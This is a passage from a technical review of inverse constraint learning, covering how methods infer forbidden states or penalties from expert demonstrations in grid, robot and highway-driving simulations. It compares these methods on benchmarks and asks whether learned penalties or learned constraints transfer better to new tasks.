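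To avoid banning everything that the demonstrations don't contain, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time and stop early.

### An example with nine cells

Suppose a robot crosses a three-by-three grid from the bottom-left cell to the top-right one, moving only right or up. There are six routes of four moves each. They earn the same reward, so each has a probability of one in six. The centre cell is forbidden, but the learning program doesn't know this. It sees three demonstrations, all of which follow the bottom edge and then the right edge. It cannot ban any cell on that route, which leaves four candidates:

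| Candidate ban | Routes it removes | Share of probability, first round | Share of probability after banning the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 of 6 | 67% | – |
| Middle of the left edge | 3 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Middle of the top edge | 3 of 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Top-left corner | 1 of 6 | 17% | 50% |

The method correctly bans the centre first, which leaves two routes, one along each pair of edges, and triples the probability of each demonstration from one-sixth to one-half. Banning any of the other three cells would double the probability again, but those cells are actually allowed. A robot free to use either route would take the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, and a single demonstration along the top edge would show that all three cells are allowed.

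The method can also miss a true ban. Suppose the top-left corner is forbidden and also lies on a hill, and climbing the hill lowers the reward by 3 units. Once the centre is banned, the route over the hill has only 5 per cent of the remaining probability. The robot would hardly ever go that way even if it could, so banning the corner barely improves the fit.

### Adding bans one at a time

Finding the best combination of bans is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so Scobee and Sastry use a greedy search. In each round, the algorithm adds the ban that removes the largest share of the remaining probability, then recalculates. If a ban leaves some state without any permitted action, the algorithm also bans the actions that lead to that state.

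They prove that after i rounds the greedy search has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best set of i bans would remove. That is 75 per cent for two bans, 70 per cent for three and never less than 63 per cent. The bound covers only the amount of probability removed. It does not guarantee that any of the bans is true.

The calculation requires the share of paths that enter a given cell at least once. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm computes the expected number of visits, which counts a path twice if it enters the cell twice, so Scobee and Sastry modified it to count each path at most once.

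Their stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over paths is from the demonstrated one. The search ends when the next ban would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. A ban that removes a share p of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by −log(1 − p), so their threshold of 0.1 allows only bans that remove more than 9.5 per cent. In the nine-cell example, the false second ban removes 50 per cent and is accepted, while the true ban on the hilltop corner removes 5 per cent and is rejected. More demonstrations help by showing more paths that the method may not ban, but they do not change this cut-off.

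Scobee and Sastry tested the method on people walking around an obstacle and on a 9 by 9 grid, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and prefers short paths. With 100 demonstrations on the grid, the algorithm's inferred bans on a feature, an action and individual states matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move.

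They also measured the false positive rate, the share of inferred bans that do not exist in the true task. This rate rose as they lowered the threshold and fell as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely but had a high false positive rate. A close match to the demonstrated paths is therefore weak evidence that the inferred bans are correct.

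The method works only if the demonstrator never breaks a constraint. If one trip in a hundred crosses the forbidden centre cell, the demonstrations have zero likelihood under that constraint, so the algorithm cannot infer it.

### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Many real rules have exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore infer a price for breaking each rule instead of a ban. They keep the nominal weights θ fixed and subtract a list of prices p:

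θ_with rules = θ_nominal − p

On a 9 by 9 grid there are 92 possible penalties, one for each of the 81 cells, 8 moves and 3 colour labels. The algorithm fits them with the usual maximum-entropy update, applied only to the unknown part of the reward. It tolerates occasional violations and works even when moves sometimes fail at random.

In the grids, each straight move carries a penalty of 4 and breaking a rule carries a penalty of 50. An agent will therefore make up to 12 extra straight moves to avoid breaking a rule, but will break it if avoiding it would take 13 or more.

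To compare their prices with Scobee and Sastry's bans, they convert each one into a number between 0 and 1:

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp( −(price − σ) / σ ))

where σ pools the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. Glazier and colleagues call ζ the probability that something is constrained, but it is really a rescaled price. Even a price of zero gives 27 per cent, while a price of σ gives 50 per cent and a price of 3σ gives 88 per cent. They counted anything from 60 per cent upwards as a ban. On Scobee and Sastry's own grid, this produced a better result with few demonstrations and about the same result with more.

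The next test used random grids, with a penalty of 50 for breaking a rule and a 10 per cent chance that a move would fail. The method almost never added a rule that did not exist, and it rarely underestimated a real one. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, no longer reports missed rules, because demonstrations contain little or no information about a blocked cell that no reasonable path approaches. Like the collapsed bridge, such a cell still matters if the robot gets a new destination.

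The 2021 paper also tested ways to balance the rules against the goal. It combined a policy that ignores the rules with one that follows them, using a psychological model in which attention shifts between two considerations. On 100 random grids, this method gave shorter paths and fewer violations than a weighted average of the two policies. The demonstrations came from a program, so the experiment does not show whether people make the same trade-offs.

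### From grids to continuous control

A robot that moves continuously has too many possible states for an algorithm to try banning each one. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of bans with a neural network that gives each state and action a feasibility ζ(s, a), close to 1 if it seems allowed and close to 0 if it seems forbidden. The feasibility of a whole path τ is the product of the values for its steps, and it takes the place of the yes-or-no test in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood:

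log P(D) / N = average over demonstrations of [ r(τ) + log ζ(τ) ] − log Σ exp( r(τ) ) ζ(τ)

The final sum covers all possible paths. To increase this likelihood, the network's weights have to change in the direction

(average gradient of log ζ on the expert's paths) − (average gradient of log ζ on the current policy's paths)

Each update therefore raises the feasibility of places where the expert goes and lowers it where the current policy goes. Training alternates between two steps:

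1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Record trips with that policy, compare them with the demonstrations, and update the network.

Suppose a robot earns reward for distance and the expert never crosses a certain line. The first policy has no constraint, so it runs past the line. The update lowers the feasibility of everything beyond the line, and the next policy has to stop sooner. Where the policy and the expert both go, the two averages roughly cancel and the feasibility stays high.

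Retraining the policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network several times on the same trips, reweighting each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one. They retrain the policy once the constraint has changed too much for the old trips to be reliable. They also penalise feasibilities below 1, which discourages unnecessary constraints, as the stopping threshold does in the greedy search.

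The goal is to learn a hard constraint, but training has to use a soft one. The network's output never reaches 1, so every path counts as violating the constraint to some degree, and allowing no violation would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues instead allow a very small amount.

Two of the three tasks used to test the method involve simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose state consists of 113 numbers. Both robots earn reward for covering distance and can run backwards more easily than forwards, but the imposed constraint forbids going further back than −3 on the x-axis. In the third task, an agent should drive around a track that has gold tiles worth 3 points each. Without a constraint, it moves back and forth on a single tile, which earns more than driving around the track. The method reached the expert's performance on all three tasks.

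An adversarial method also did well. It trains a network to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's and adds the natural logarithm of the network's output to the reward. An output of 0.01 lowers a step's reward by 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the output approaches zero. A plain classifier, trained to separate expert trips from trips by an agent that ignored the constraint, did much worse.

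These networks give only a single estimate for each situation and don't show how much evidence supports it. The variational method of Liu and colleagues instead gives each state-action pair a Beta distribution over its feasibility, with parameters a and b and a mean of a / (a + b). Parameters of 9 and 1 give a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.09, while 0.9 and 0.1 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.21. Training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution. The policy must then satisfy constraints sampled from the learned distributions, so it is more cautious where those distributions are wide.

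### The benchmark

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested constraint inference on their own tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues' benchmark compared four methods on the same seven tasks. Five tasks limit a simulated robot's position along one axis. The other two involve highway driving, one with a speed limit of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and one with a minimum gap of 20 m to other cars.

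The highway scenes come from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, which Liu and colleagues divided into 3,041 scenarios. The program controls one randomly chosen car, while the vehicles around it follow the recorded paths of human drivers. It receives 76 numbers, such as the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles, and must reach the destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. Trained agents, rather than people, gave the demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues kept only the trips without a violation.

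The experimenters chose limits that an agent could learn to respect. They also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but many recorded cars were already going faster than that when the scene began, so a violation was certain. When the required gap to the car ahead was 40 or 60 m, even an agent that knew the rule kept driving off the road to maintain it. The usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead would mean a gap of about 60 m at HighD's average speed of around 30 m/s, while a gap of 20 m is only two-thirds of a second. The highway tasks therefore show whether a method can find a limit that experimenters set, not whether it would find the margins that careful drivers keep.

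Each cell in the table gives the violation rate, followed by the average reward collected before any violation:

| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum-entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%; 3,478 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,025 | 0%; 3,806 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,214 | 0%; 11,956 | 0%; 8,546 | 2%; 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
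| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 142 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14%; −19.1 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the highway, 14 per cent for speed and 19 per cent for distance, but by far the lowest rewards. Its car left the road much more often than the others, which explains the low rewards. This may also explain some of the low violation rate, since a car that leaves the road early has less time to speed. The difference between its speed violation rate and the variational method's 24 per cent is not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

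The variational method broke the highway limits significantly less often than Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. The rates were 24 against 31 per cent for speed, and 31 against 41 per cent for distance. The variational method's reward was also significantly higher in the distance task, but not in the speed task. These violation rates are still far too high for a hard constraint, given that every demonstration obeyed the limits. All the methods also had problems with collisions, particularly in the distance task.

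No method was consistently best on the robots either. The pendulum task was hard for all of them because the cart earns more near the forbidden area. It earns 0.1 per step at positions of 0 and above, and 1 per step at −0.01 and below, but it must not reach −0.015. This leaves a strip only 0.005 wide that is both safe and well rewarded. The adversarial method overshot it on every trip. On the Walker task, the same method never broke the limit but earned less than a third of the variational method's reward.

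Liu and colleagues also imposed both highway limits at once. Violation rates stayed about the same as with one limit, but rewards fell considerably. On the robots, random noise in the dynamics did little harm until it became large. A moderate amount even reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy method, because it led them to infer stricter constraints.

### Demonstrations that break the rule

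To test how much the methods depend on experts obeying the constraint, Liu and colleagues made the experts take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrated trips contained a violation. They ran this test only on the robots. The more violations the demonstrations contained, the more often the learned policies broke the constraint and the less reward they collected. The adversarial method and the classifier were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

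The update rule helps explain why the maximum-entropy method degrades gradually as violations appear in the demonstrations, whereas a single violation makes Scobee and Sastry's method discard a ban. The update lowers the feasibility of a place if the policy goes there more often than the expert does, and raises it if the policy goes there less often. If the network can adjust each place separately, the feasibility stops changing when both visit equally often. So if the expert occasionally crosses a boundary, the policy learns to cross it about as often.

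The violations in this test were random slips. The test did not include violations made for a reason, such as a driver speeding only when late.

### Constraint sets that are too large

A policy can match the expert even when the inferred constraint is wrong. Liu and colleagues compared the recovered bans with the true ones cell by cell on four 7-by-7 maps. All the methods except the adversarial one mostly produced policies that matched the expert's well, but in most cases the recovered set of bans was larger than the true one. The maximum-entropy and variational methods both include a term that should keep the set small, but it had little effect.

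A low violation rate does not rule out this kind of error, because extra bans only restrict a policy further. In the nine-cell example, a program that bans the centre, the left edge and the top edge reproduces every demonstration. If someone then sends the robot to the top-left corner, it has no permitted route.

An incomplete nominal reward is one cause of falsely inferred constraints, as with the steep hill that a demonstrator merely dislikes. Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that if an expert departs from the expected behaviour in a safe area, the method marks the skipped states as forbidden.

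Some enlargement is correct in systems with momentum, because an ideal method also forbids states from which failure is unavoidable, as with the car speeding towards a wall. But an agent that moves one cell at a time can usually turn aside before it enters a forbidden cell, so this is unlikely to explain the extra bans on the grids.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Yang and Sibai use an inferred constraint to build a safety filter. The filter leaves a controller's commands unchanged unless they would take the system out of the safe region, and then it makes the smallest change that keeps the system inside. They tested it in four simulations, including a car-like robot avoiding an obstacle and a quadrotor avoiding the ground. It did better than two earlier methods and about as well as a filter trained on the true safety labels. The conditions were favourable because the learner had the same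 controller that the experts followed, and the experts departed from it only for safety, so every departure was evidence of danger.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue against judging the safety of a whole path by multiplying the feasibilities of its steps. A path of 1,000 steps, each with a feasibility of 0.99, has an overall feasibility of only 0.00004, and one doubtful stretch can make an otherwise good path look unsafe. A very high reward, however, can outweigh real uncertainty about a step.

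SafeQIL uses a network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s belongs among the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring an explicit constraint. In familiar states the agent receives the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones it receives log φ(s), which is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the demonstrated action in a comparable state. The agent can thus still learn to return to safety after stepping into an unfamiliar state.

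They compared SafeQIL with the older methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulations with built-in safety costs. A person controlling the robot by keyboard provided 40 demonstrations of each task, all with a cost of zero. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost per trip:

| Task | Agent with no constraint | Variational | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
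|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 27.5; 49 | 21.9; 63 | 5.3; 34 | 11.4; 0 |
| Circling within boundaries | 58.8; 392 | 26.3; 5 | 27.1; 29 | 24.3; 0 |
| Pressing buttons with a car | 19.5; 299 | −14.1; 35 | −3.8; 70 | 14.1; 0 |
| Pushing an object with a car | 1.5; 245 | −9.1; 56 | −0.6; 57 | 7.5; 0 |

The variational method did best where the constraint was a simple boundary, much like the position limits in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. With obstacles, it had a higher cost than an agent given no information about the constraint. Anwar and colleagues' method had a higher cost than SafeQIL on all four tasks, in both configurations that Papadopoulos and Vouros tried. They tuned the two older methods mainly on the first task, which may have worsened those methods' results on the others.

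SafeQIL's advantage is smaller than its costs suggest. It earned a negative reward on both car tasks, where the human demonstrator earned 14.1 and 7.5 without any cost, so it was safe partly because it achieved little. Its cost when pressing buttons also varied widely across the three training runs, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 73.

The alternating loop learns where the limits are by letting a policy cross them, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) addresses this danger with a method called CF-KKT, which first learns a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations. It then takes short stretches of each demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly, and predicts the outcome with the model. If a variation would earn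 more than the expert's own actions, including the estimated value of the state where it ends, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is valid if the expert is optimal and the model is exact, because the expert would have chosen the better variation if it were allowed. Scobee and Sastry reason the same way about attractive paths that nobody took, whereas CF-KKT considers small changes in a movement.

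Zhang and colleagues compared the region that each method marked as unsafe with the true unsafe region in four simulated mazes. The overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs examples of possibly unsafe behaviour. This score does not show whether a method forbids too much, because they set each method's threshold so that it always marked 15 per cent of the maze as unsafe.

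On five robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint spent 35 to 97 per cent fewer time steps in violation than those trained with ICSDICE's. For one version of the Ant, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in a 1,000-step trip, and the reward rose slightly. These figures are not comparable with the benchmark's violation rates, which count trips rather than time steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a simpler version of their method could locate a limit exactly when given the form of the constraint. From one demonstration, it estimated HalfCheetah's limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3, while ICSDICE estimated −1.23. For the Ant, which has the same true limit, their method estimated −2.05, which would forbid almost one unit of safe ground, and ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit too far. Zhang and colleagues link their method's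 error to the Ant's demonstrations, which fitted the mathematical conditions for optimal behaviour less well than the others did.

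## Penalties and constraints compared on new tasks

A learned penalty and a learned constraint can produce the same behaviour on the demonstrated task but different behaviour when the reward or the environment changes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Some argue that ordinary reward learning, which adds a learned penalty to the known reward, is simpler and trains more reliably than constraint inference. Others argue that only an explicit constraint keeps a program safe on a new task.

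### The case for a learned penalty

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the three nested searches of constraint inference. Let J(π, r) be the expected total that policy π earns under reward r, and let π_E be the expert's policy. The methods then solve

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

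The cost function c and its weight λ are chosen to make the expert compare as well as possible with the best policy under the current penalty.

The weight λ appears only in the product λc, so a cost of 1 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a weight of 1. If the cost function can take any size, there is no need to search over λ, and the problem becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. Anwar and colleagues' method still needs λ because its network outputs costs between 0 and 1, which must be scaled up to make the penalty large enough. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post about the same work, notes that the extra layer of search may make inferring constraints under a known reward harder than inferring the whole reward, even though it looks like the easier problem.

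Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five robot tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five training runs per task. Their basic version limits the penalty to between 0 and 20. The full version removes the limit and instead discourages any cost on states the expert visited, which should have none. It also estimates future reward and future penalty with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the penalty network so that it can adapt as the penalty changes.

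Four statistics, including the mean and the median, summarised the results across tasks. On all four, the full version collected significantly more reward before any violation than Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. The full and basic versions each had a significantly lower violation rate than that method on three of the four. Most of the full version's gain in reward over the basic version came from replacing the limit with the penalty on the expert's states.

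The benchmark results had suggested that constraint inference copes better with demonstrations that break the rule. Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on HalfCheetah, with violations in 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations. Their method and the maximum-entropy method both kept violations near zero. Theirs collected more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20 per cent of the demonstrations broke the rule.

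Some of the advantage may come from the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than from penalties. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with SAC, while the benchmark's version of the maximum-entropy method uses PPO. When they rebuilt constraint inference on SAC, none of six settings did well on every task. Their own results also varied widely between runs, and they conclude only that reward learning can compete with constraint inference, not that it is always better. All of these tests scored a policy on the task it had learned from.

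### The same penalty on a new task

Yue and colleagues compared penalties and constraints before and after a change of task. On the original task, their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for constraint inference by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 100 at γ = 0.9. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, because a constraint has to forbid those actions, while a penalty only has to make the expert's choice the best one. These are worst-case bounds, but the penalty also trained faster in their experiments.

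Yue and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a grid of two columns and five rows. A robot starts at the bottom of the left column and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the top of it. The middle cell of that column is forbidden, so the expert detours through the right column. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, going straight from the cell just below the forbidden one is worth 4.9, and the detour is worth 2.4. Any penalty above 2.5 for entering the forbidden cell therefore reproduces the detour. They use a penalty of 3, which lowers the value of going straight to 1.9.

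In the new environment the goal is worth 20, and the robot sometimes slips in four of the cells. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 after the penalty, while the detour is worth only 4.0, so the robot enters the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have caused this even without the slipping, because it raises the penalty needed to keep the robot out of the cell from 2.5 to 5.

The main experiment used four grids of 7 by 7 cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 in each original grid and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Policies based on the transferred penalties entered forbidden cells. With the transferred constraints, the constraint cost fell to zero and the reward approached that of an expert in the new grid.

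This change of task puts a penalty at a particular disadvantage. Multiplying every reward by 15 does not change which permitted policy is best, but it makes a fixed penalty 15 times smaller relative to the rewards. An engineer who knew about the change could also multiply the penalty by 15. The HalfCheetah test made a smaller change, raising rewards by only 10 per cent and adding some noise to the robot's observations. The penalty again prevented violations on the original task but not on the new one, while the constraint transferred better. Training stops increasing a penalty once it is large enough for the learner to match the expert, so it may leave little margin for even a small change.

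Another test on one of the grids measured that margin under a soft constraint. The penalty was safe when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4 and unsafe when it was worth 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The inferred constraint was safe at all six values.

Soft constraints can also fail to transfer, though for a different reason. Suppose entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the expert stays out. An inferred cost of 0.85 explains this equally well. If the dynamics change so that an attempt to enter succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, the inferred expected cost falls to 0.765, which is within the budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds it. The error would not matter under a hard constraint, because any positive expected cost would rule out the attempt.

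Hugessen and colleagues suggest treating the learned function as the cost in a constrained problem and finding a new weight λ for each new task, rather than reusing the penalty at its old size. In the two-column grid, the learned penalty of 3 would then only mark which cell to avoid, and λ would rise with the value of the goal. Yue and colleagues' experiments are therefore evidence against transferring a fixed penalty, but not against using reward learning to locate the constraint. Neither group tested a learned cost with a new λ on a new task.

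Converting a penalty into a constraint could make some errors worse. If the learned function has a small positive value on a permitted state that the expert never visited, a fixed penalty discourages the state slightly, whereas a constraint with a budget of zero forbids it.

### A safe set from drivers with different goals

Both groups assume that the demonstrator's reward is known, but Lindner and colleagues drop that assumption. In their setting, several demonstrators have different, unrecorded goals, such as turning left or turning right, and share only the constraints.

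Their method relies on the earlier result that any mixture of safe policies is safe. Suppose two features matter, the share of time spent speeding (x) and the share spent too close to the car ahead (y). Three drivers, all within the rules, have these averages:

| Driver | Speeding, x | Following too closely, y |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.4 | 0 |
| Impatient | 0 | 0.2 |

The mixtures of these drivers fill the triangle between the three points, which mathematicians call their convex hull. It consists of all the points with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and

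x + 2y ≤ 0.4

A policy at (0.2, 0.05) lies inside, since 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. It has the same averages as someone who drives like the fast driver half the time, like the impatient driver a quarter of the time and like the cautious driver the other quarter. It is therefore safe if the true cost is a weighted sum of x and y, whatever the weights.

A policy at (0.3, 0.15) lies outside the triangle, because 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. It may still be legal, since it would break neither rule if the real rules are "speed at most 40 per cent of the time" and "follow too closely at most 20 per cent of the time". But the real rule could also be the single inequality above, and the three drivers' behaviour fits both possibilities. A fourth safe driver at (0.4, 0.2) would show that the policy is legal, by extending the triangle to a rectangle that includes it.

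A program turns the edges of the hull into inequalities like the one above and gives them to a standard constrained planner along with a new reward. The planner doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards, and the demonstrators must have driven safely but not necessarily optimally. Lindner and colleagues also prove that if the demonstrators are optimal for rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new ones, the loss from being too cautious shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. In practice, the program estimates each driver's averages from a limited number of trips, so a corner of the hull may fall slightly outside the true limit, which makes the safety guarantee approximate.

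The hull can still apply when the environment changes because it restricts the averages that the actions produce, not the actions themselves. In heavier traffic, repeating the fast driver's old actions might lead to following other cars closely much more often. The planner then has to look for different actions that bring the averages back inside the triangle, though there may be none.

### Grids and a simulated junction

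Lindner and colleagues first tested the method on 100 random grids of 10 by 10 cells, each with 20 goals and 10 cells that an agent could visit only a limited amount. They compared it with three ways of learning penalties. One inferred a separate reward from each demonstrator and averaged them, one learned a shared penalty together with the individual rewards, and one was given the true rewards and learned only the shared penalty. They also compared it with an idealised form of imitation, which stored the demonstrators' exact policies and picked the best one for each new reward.

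None of the penalty methods produced safe policies, even when the rewards came from the same distribution as in the demonstrations. The convex hull method produced safe policies in that setting, with new goals, and when the experimenters removed the random moves that had affected a fifth of the agent's steps. Idealised imitation did exactly as well in the first two settings, but its policies were unsafe without the random moves.

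The driving test used a four-way junction in Highway Env. The car could turn left, turn right or go straight, and the constraints covered speed, distance to other vehicles, crashes and leaving the road. A program generated the demonstrations by optimising different rewards under these shared constraints. For a new task, the methods were trained on left and right turns only and then tested on going straight. For a new environment, they were trained among very defensive drivers and then tested among very aggressive ones.

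Policies learned with the hull had few violations in all the settings, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. Policies from reward learning earned reasonable rewards but often broke the constraints. Their cars usually avoided crashes, which lower the reward anyway, but ignored the speed limit and the distance rule where these conflicted with the reward. Violations were considerably more frequent on the new task. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size. Idealised imitation did best on familiar tasks. It did much worse than the hull on the new task, for which it had no policy to copy, and was unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

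The hull's violation rate is low partly because of a fallback. When the planner found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there, which counts as safe but earns no reward. Lindner and colleagues checked that every policy the planner did find obeyed the true constraints. A version of reward learning with the same fallback would have been a useful comparison, but it would have needed a way to detect when its policy was unsafe.

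### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than the method:

| Test | Constraint | Change at test time | Result for the learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugessen and colleagues, robots | Hard | None | As good as constraint inference or better |
| Yue and colleagues, four grids | Hard | Reward 2 to 15 times higher, more random moves | Unsafe |
| Yue and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Hard | Reward 10% higher, noisy observations | Unsafe |
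| Yue and colleagues, one grid | Soft | Reward up to twice as high | Safe up to 1.4 times, unsafe from 1.6 |
| Lindner and colleagues, grids | Soft | None, new goals, or no random moves | Unsafe in all three |
| Lindner and colleagues, junction | Soft | None, new task, or aggressive traffic | Often unsafe |

The type of constraint probably explains why penalties failed on Lindner and colleagues' grids even when the task stayed the same. Missing information about the reward cannot be the whole reason, because one baseline used the demonstrators' true rewards and also failed. When a demonstrator with a budget randomizes between actions, a penalty can give safe and unsafe policies the same score, as in the theory. Yue and colleagues assume an expert who does not randomize, whose behavior a penalty can reproduce, and their penalty was safe until the reward increased.

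When a learned penalty fails to enforce a hard constraint, it is because the penalty is too small. In the two-column grid, the penalty was on the correct cell, and a value of 100 would have kept the robot out in both environments. Anyone who knows the rule is absolute can increase the penalty this way, but no such adjustment works in general for a budget.

Knowing the reward affects what a program can learn more than it affects whether a penalty transfers. Hugessen et al. and Yue et al. gave both approaches the correct reward, so their comparisons do not show which approach a wrong reward would harm more. When the reward is given, constraint inference can learn budgets as well as bans. The method in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2023) adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's, and so recovers a limit that the expert satisfies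 on average over a trip.

Higher rewards in a new task weaken a fixed penalty but not a hard constraint, whereas a change in the dynamics can undermine both. It can undermine an inferred constraint because, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* points out, the constraint includes a safety margin specific to the demonstrator's machine. None of the tests in the table gave the learner a car with weaker brakes or a heavier robot, so they are better evidence that constraints transfer to new goals than that they transfer to new machines.

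### One constraint from several tasks

Demonstrations of several tasks under the same rules can reduce false bans, because a place that demonstrators avoid in one task may lie on the best route for another.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) developed an early version of this idea for robots with known goals and dynamics. Their method samples paths that would have scored better on the known goal than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator chose the best allowed path, each sampled path must break the constraint somewhere. An integer program, which searches over yes-or-no choices, then finds a set of unsafe places that includes at least one place on every sampled path and none that the demonstrators visited. Sampling these paths evenly becomes difficult for a robot with many joints.

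*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sampling with reinforcement learning. It trains one policy per task, each with its own known reward, and a single cost function for all of them. Training raises the cost of states that the learned policies visit more often than the experts do, totalled across all tasks. Each task also has its own weight λ for the shared cost, which can be higher where breaking the rule earns more reward. This avoids the problem that Lindner and colleagues proved for a single shared penalty.

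Identifying a constraint completely this way takes many tasks. In a finite environment, Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, with every policy reaching the constraint's limit. A grid of 100 cells with five actions would require 500 policies. They therefore also prove a weaker guarantee. If the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution and the learner sees enough of them, its policies will be nearly as safe as the experts' and earn nearly as much reward, on average, over new tasks from that distribution. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the learner's policy could still be dangerous on a rare task.

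In their experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze from one of two starting points to one of several goal cells, which made ten tasks. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. When trained on one task, the method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging them, or taking the largest value at each place, did not fix this. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and violations. Because these policies were tested on the training tasks, the evidence that the constraint would transfer to new goals is only that it approximately matches the real walls.

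Kim and colleagues criticise the convex hull because it confines a program to what the demonstrators already did. For the three drivers above, if the reward in a new task gives speeding a weight of 1 and close following a weight of 3, the best point in the triangle is the impatient driver's, worth 0.6. Under the two separate limits, the corner at (0.4, 0.2) would be worth 1. When the reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the constraint, the best point is always a corner, so the program only matches one of the demonstrators. But a reward can also depend on things that the constraint ignores, such as the destination, and the car that learned from turns was able to drive straight on. The hull gives up some reward but can be used without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. If those rewards are known, Kim and colleagues' method makes better use of the demonstrations.

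*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to infer the shared constraint and the individual rewards together, from demonstrations that are not labeled by demonstrator. The method, MOCI, alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each path came from each type of demonstrator, then refits each type's reward weights and adds bans. A ban must improve the likelihood of all the demonstrations combined. The greedy search for bans is otherwise much like Scobee and Sastry's.

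The test grids contained grass, rocks and water. Ten demonstrations came from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. On a 25-cell grid, MOCI recovered the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Each wrongly classified cell adds 0.04, so an error of 0.25 corresponds to about six wrong cells and MOCI's error to less than one.

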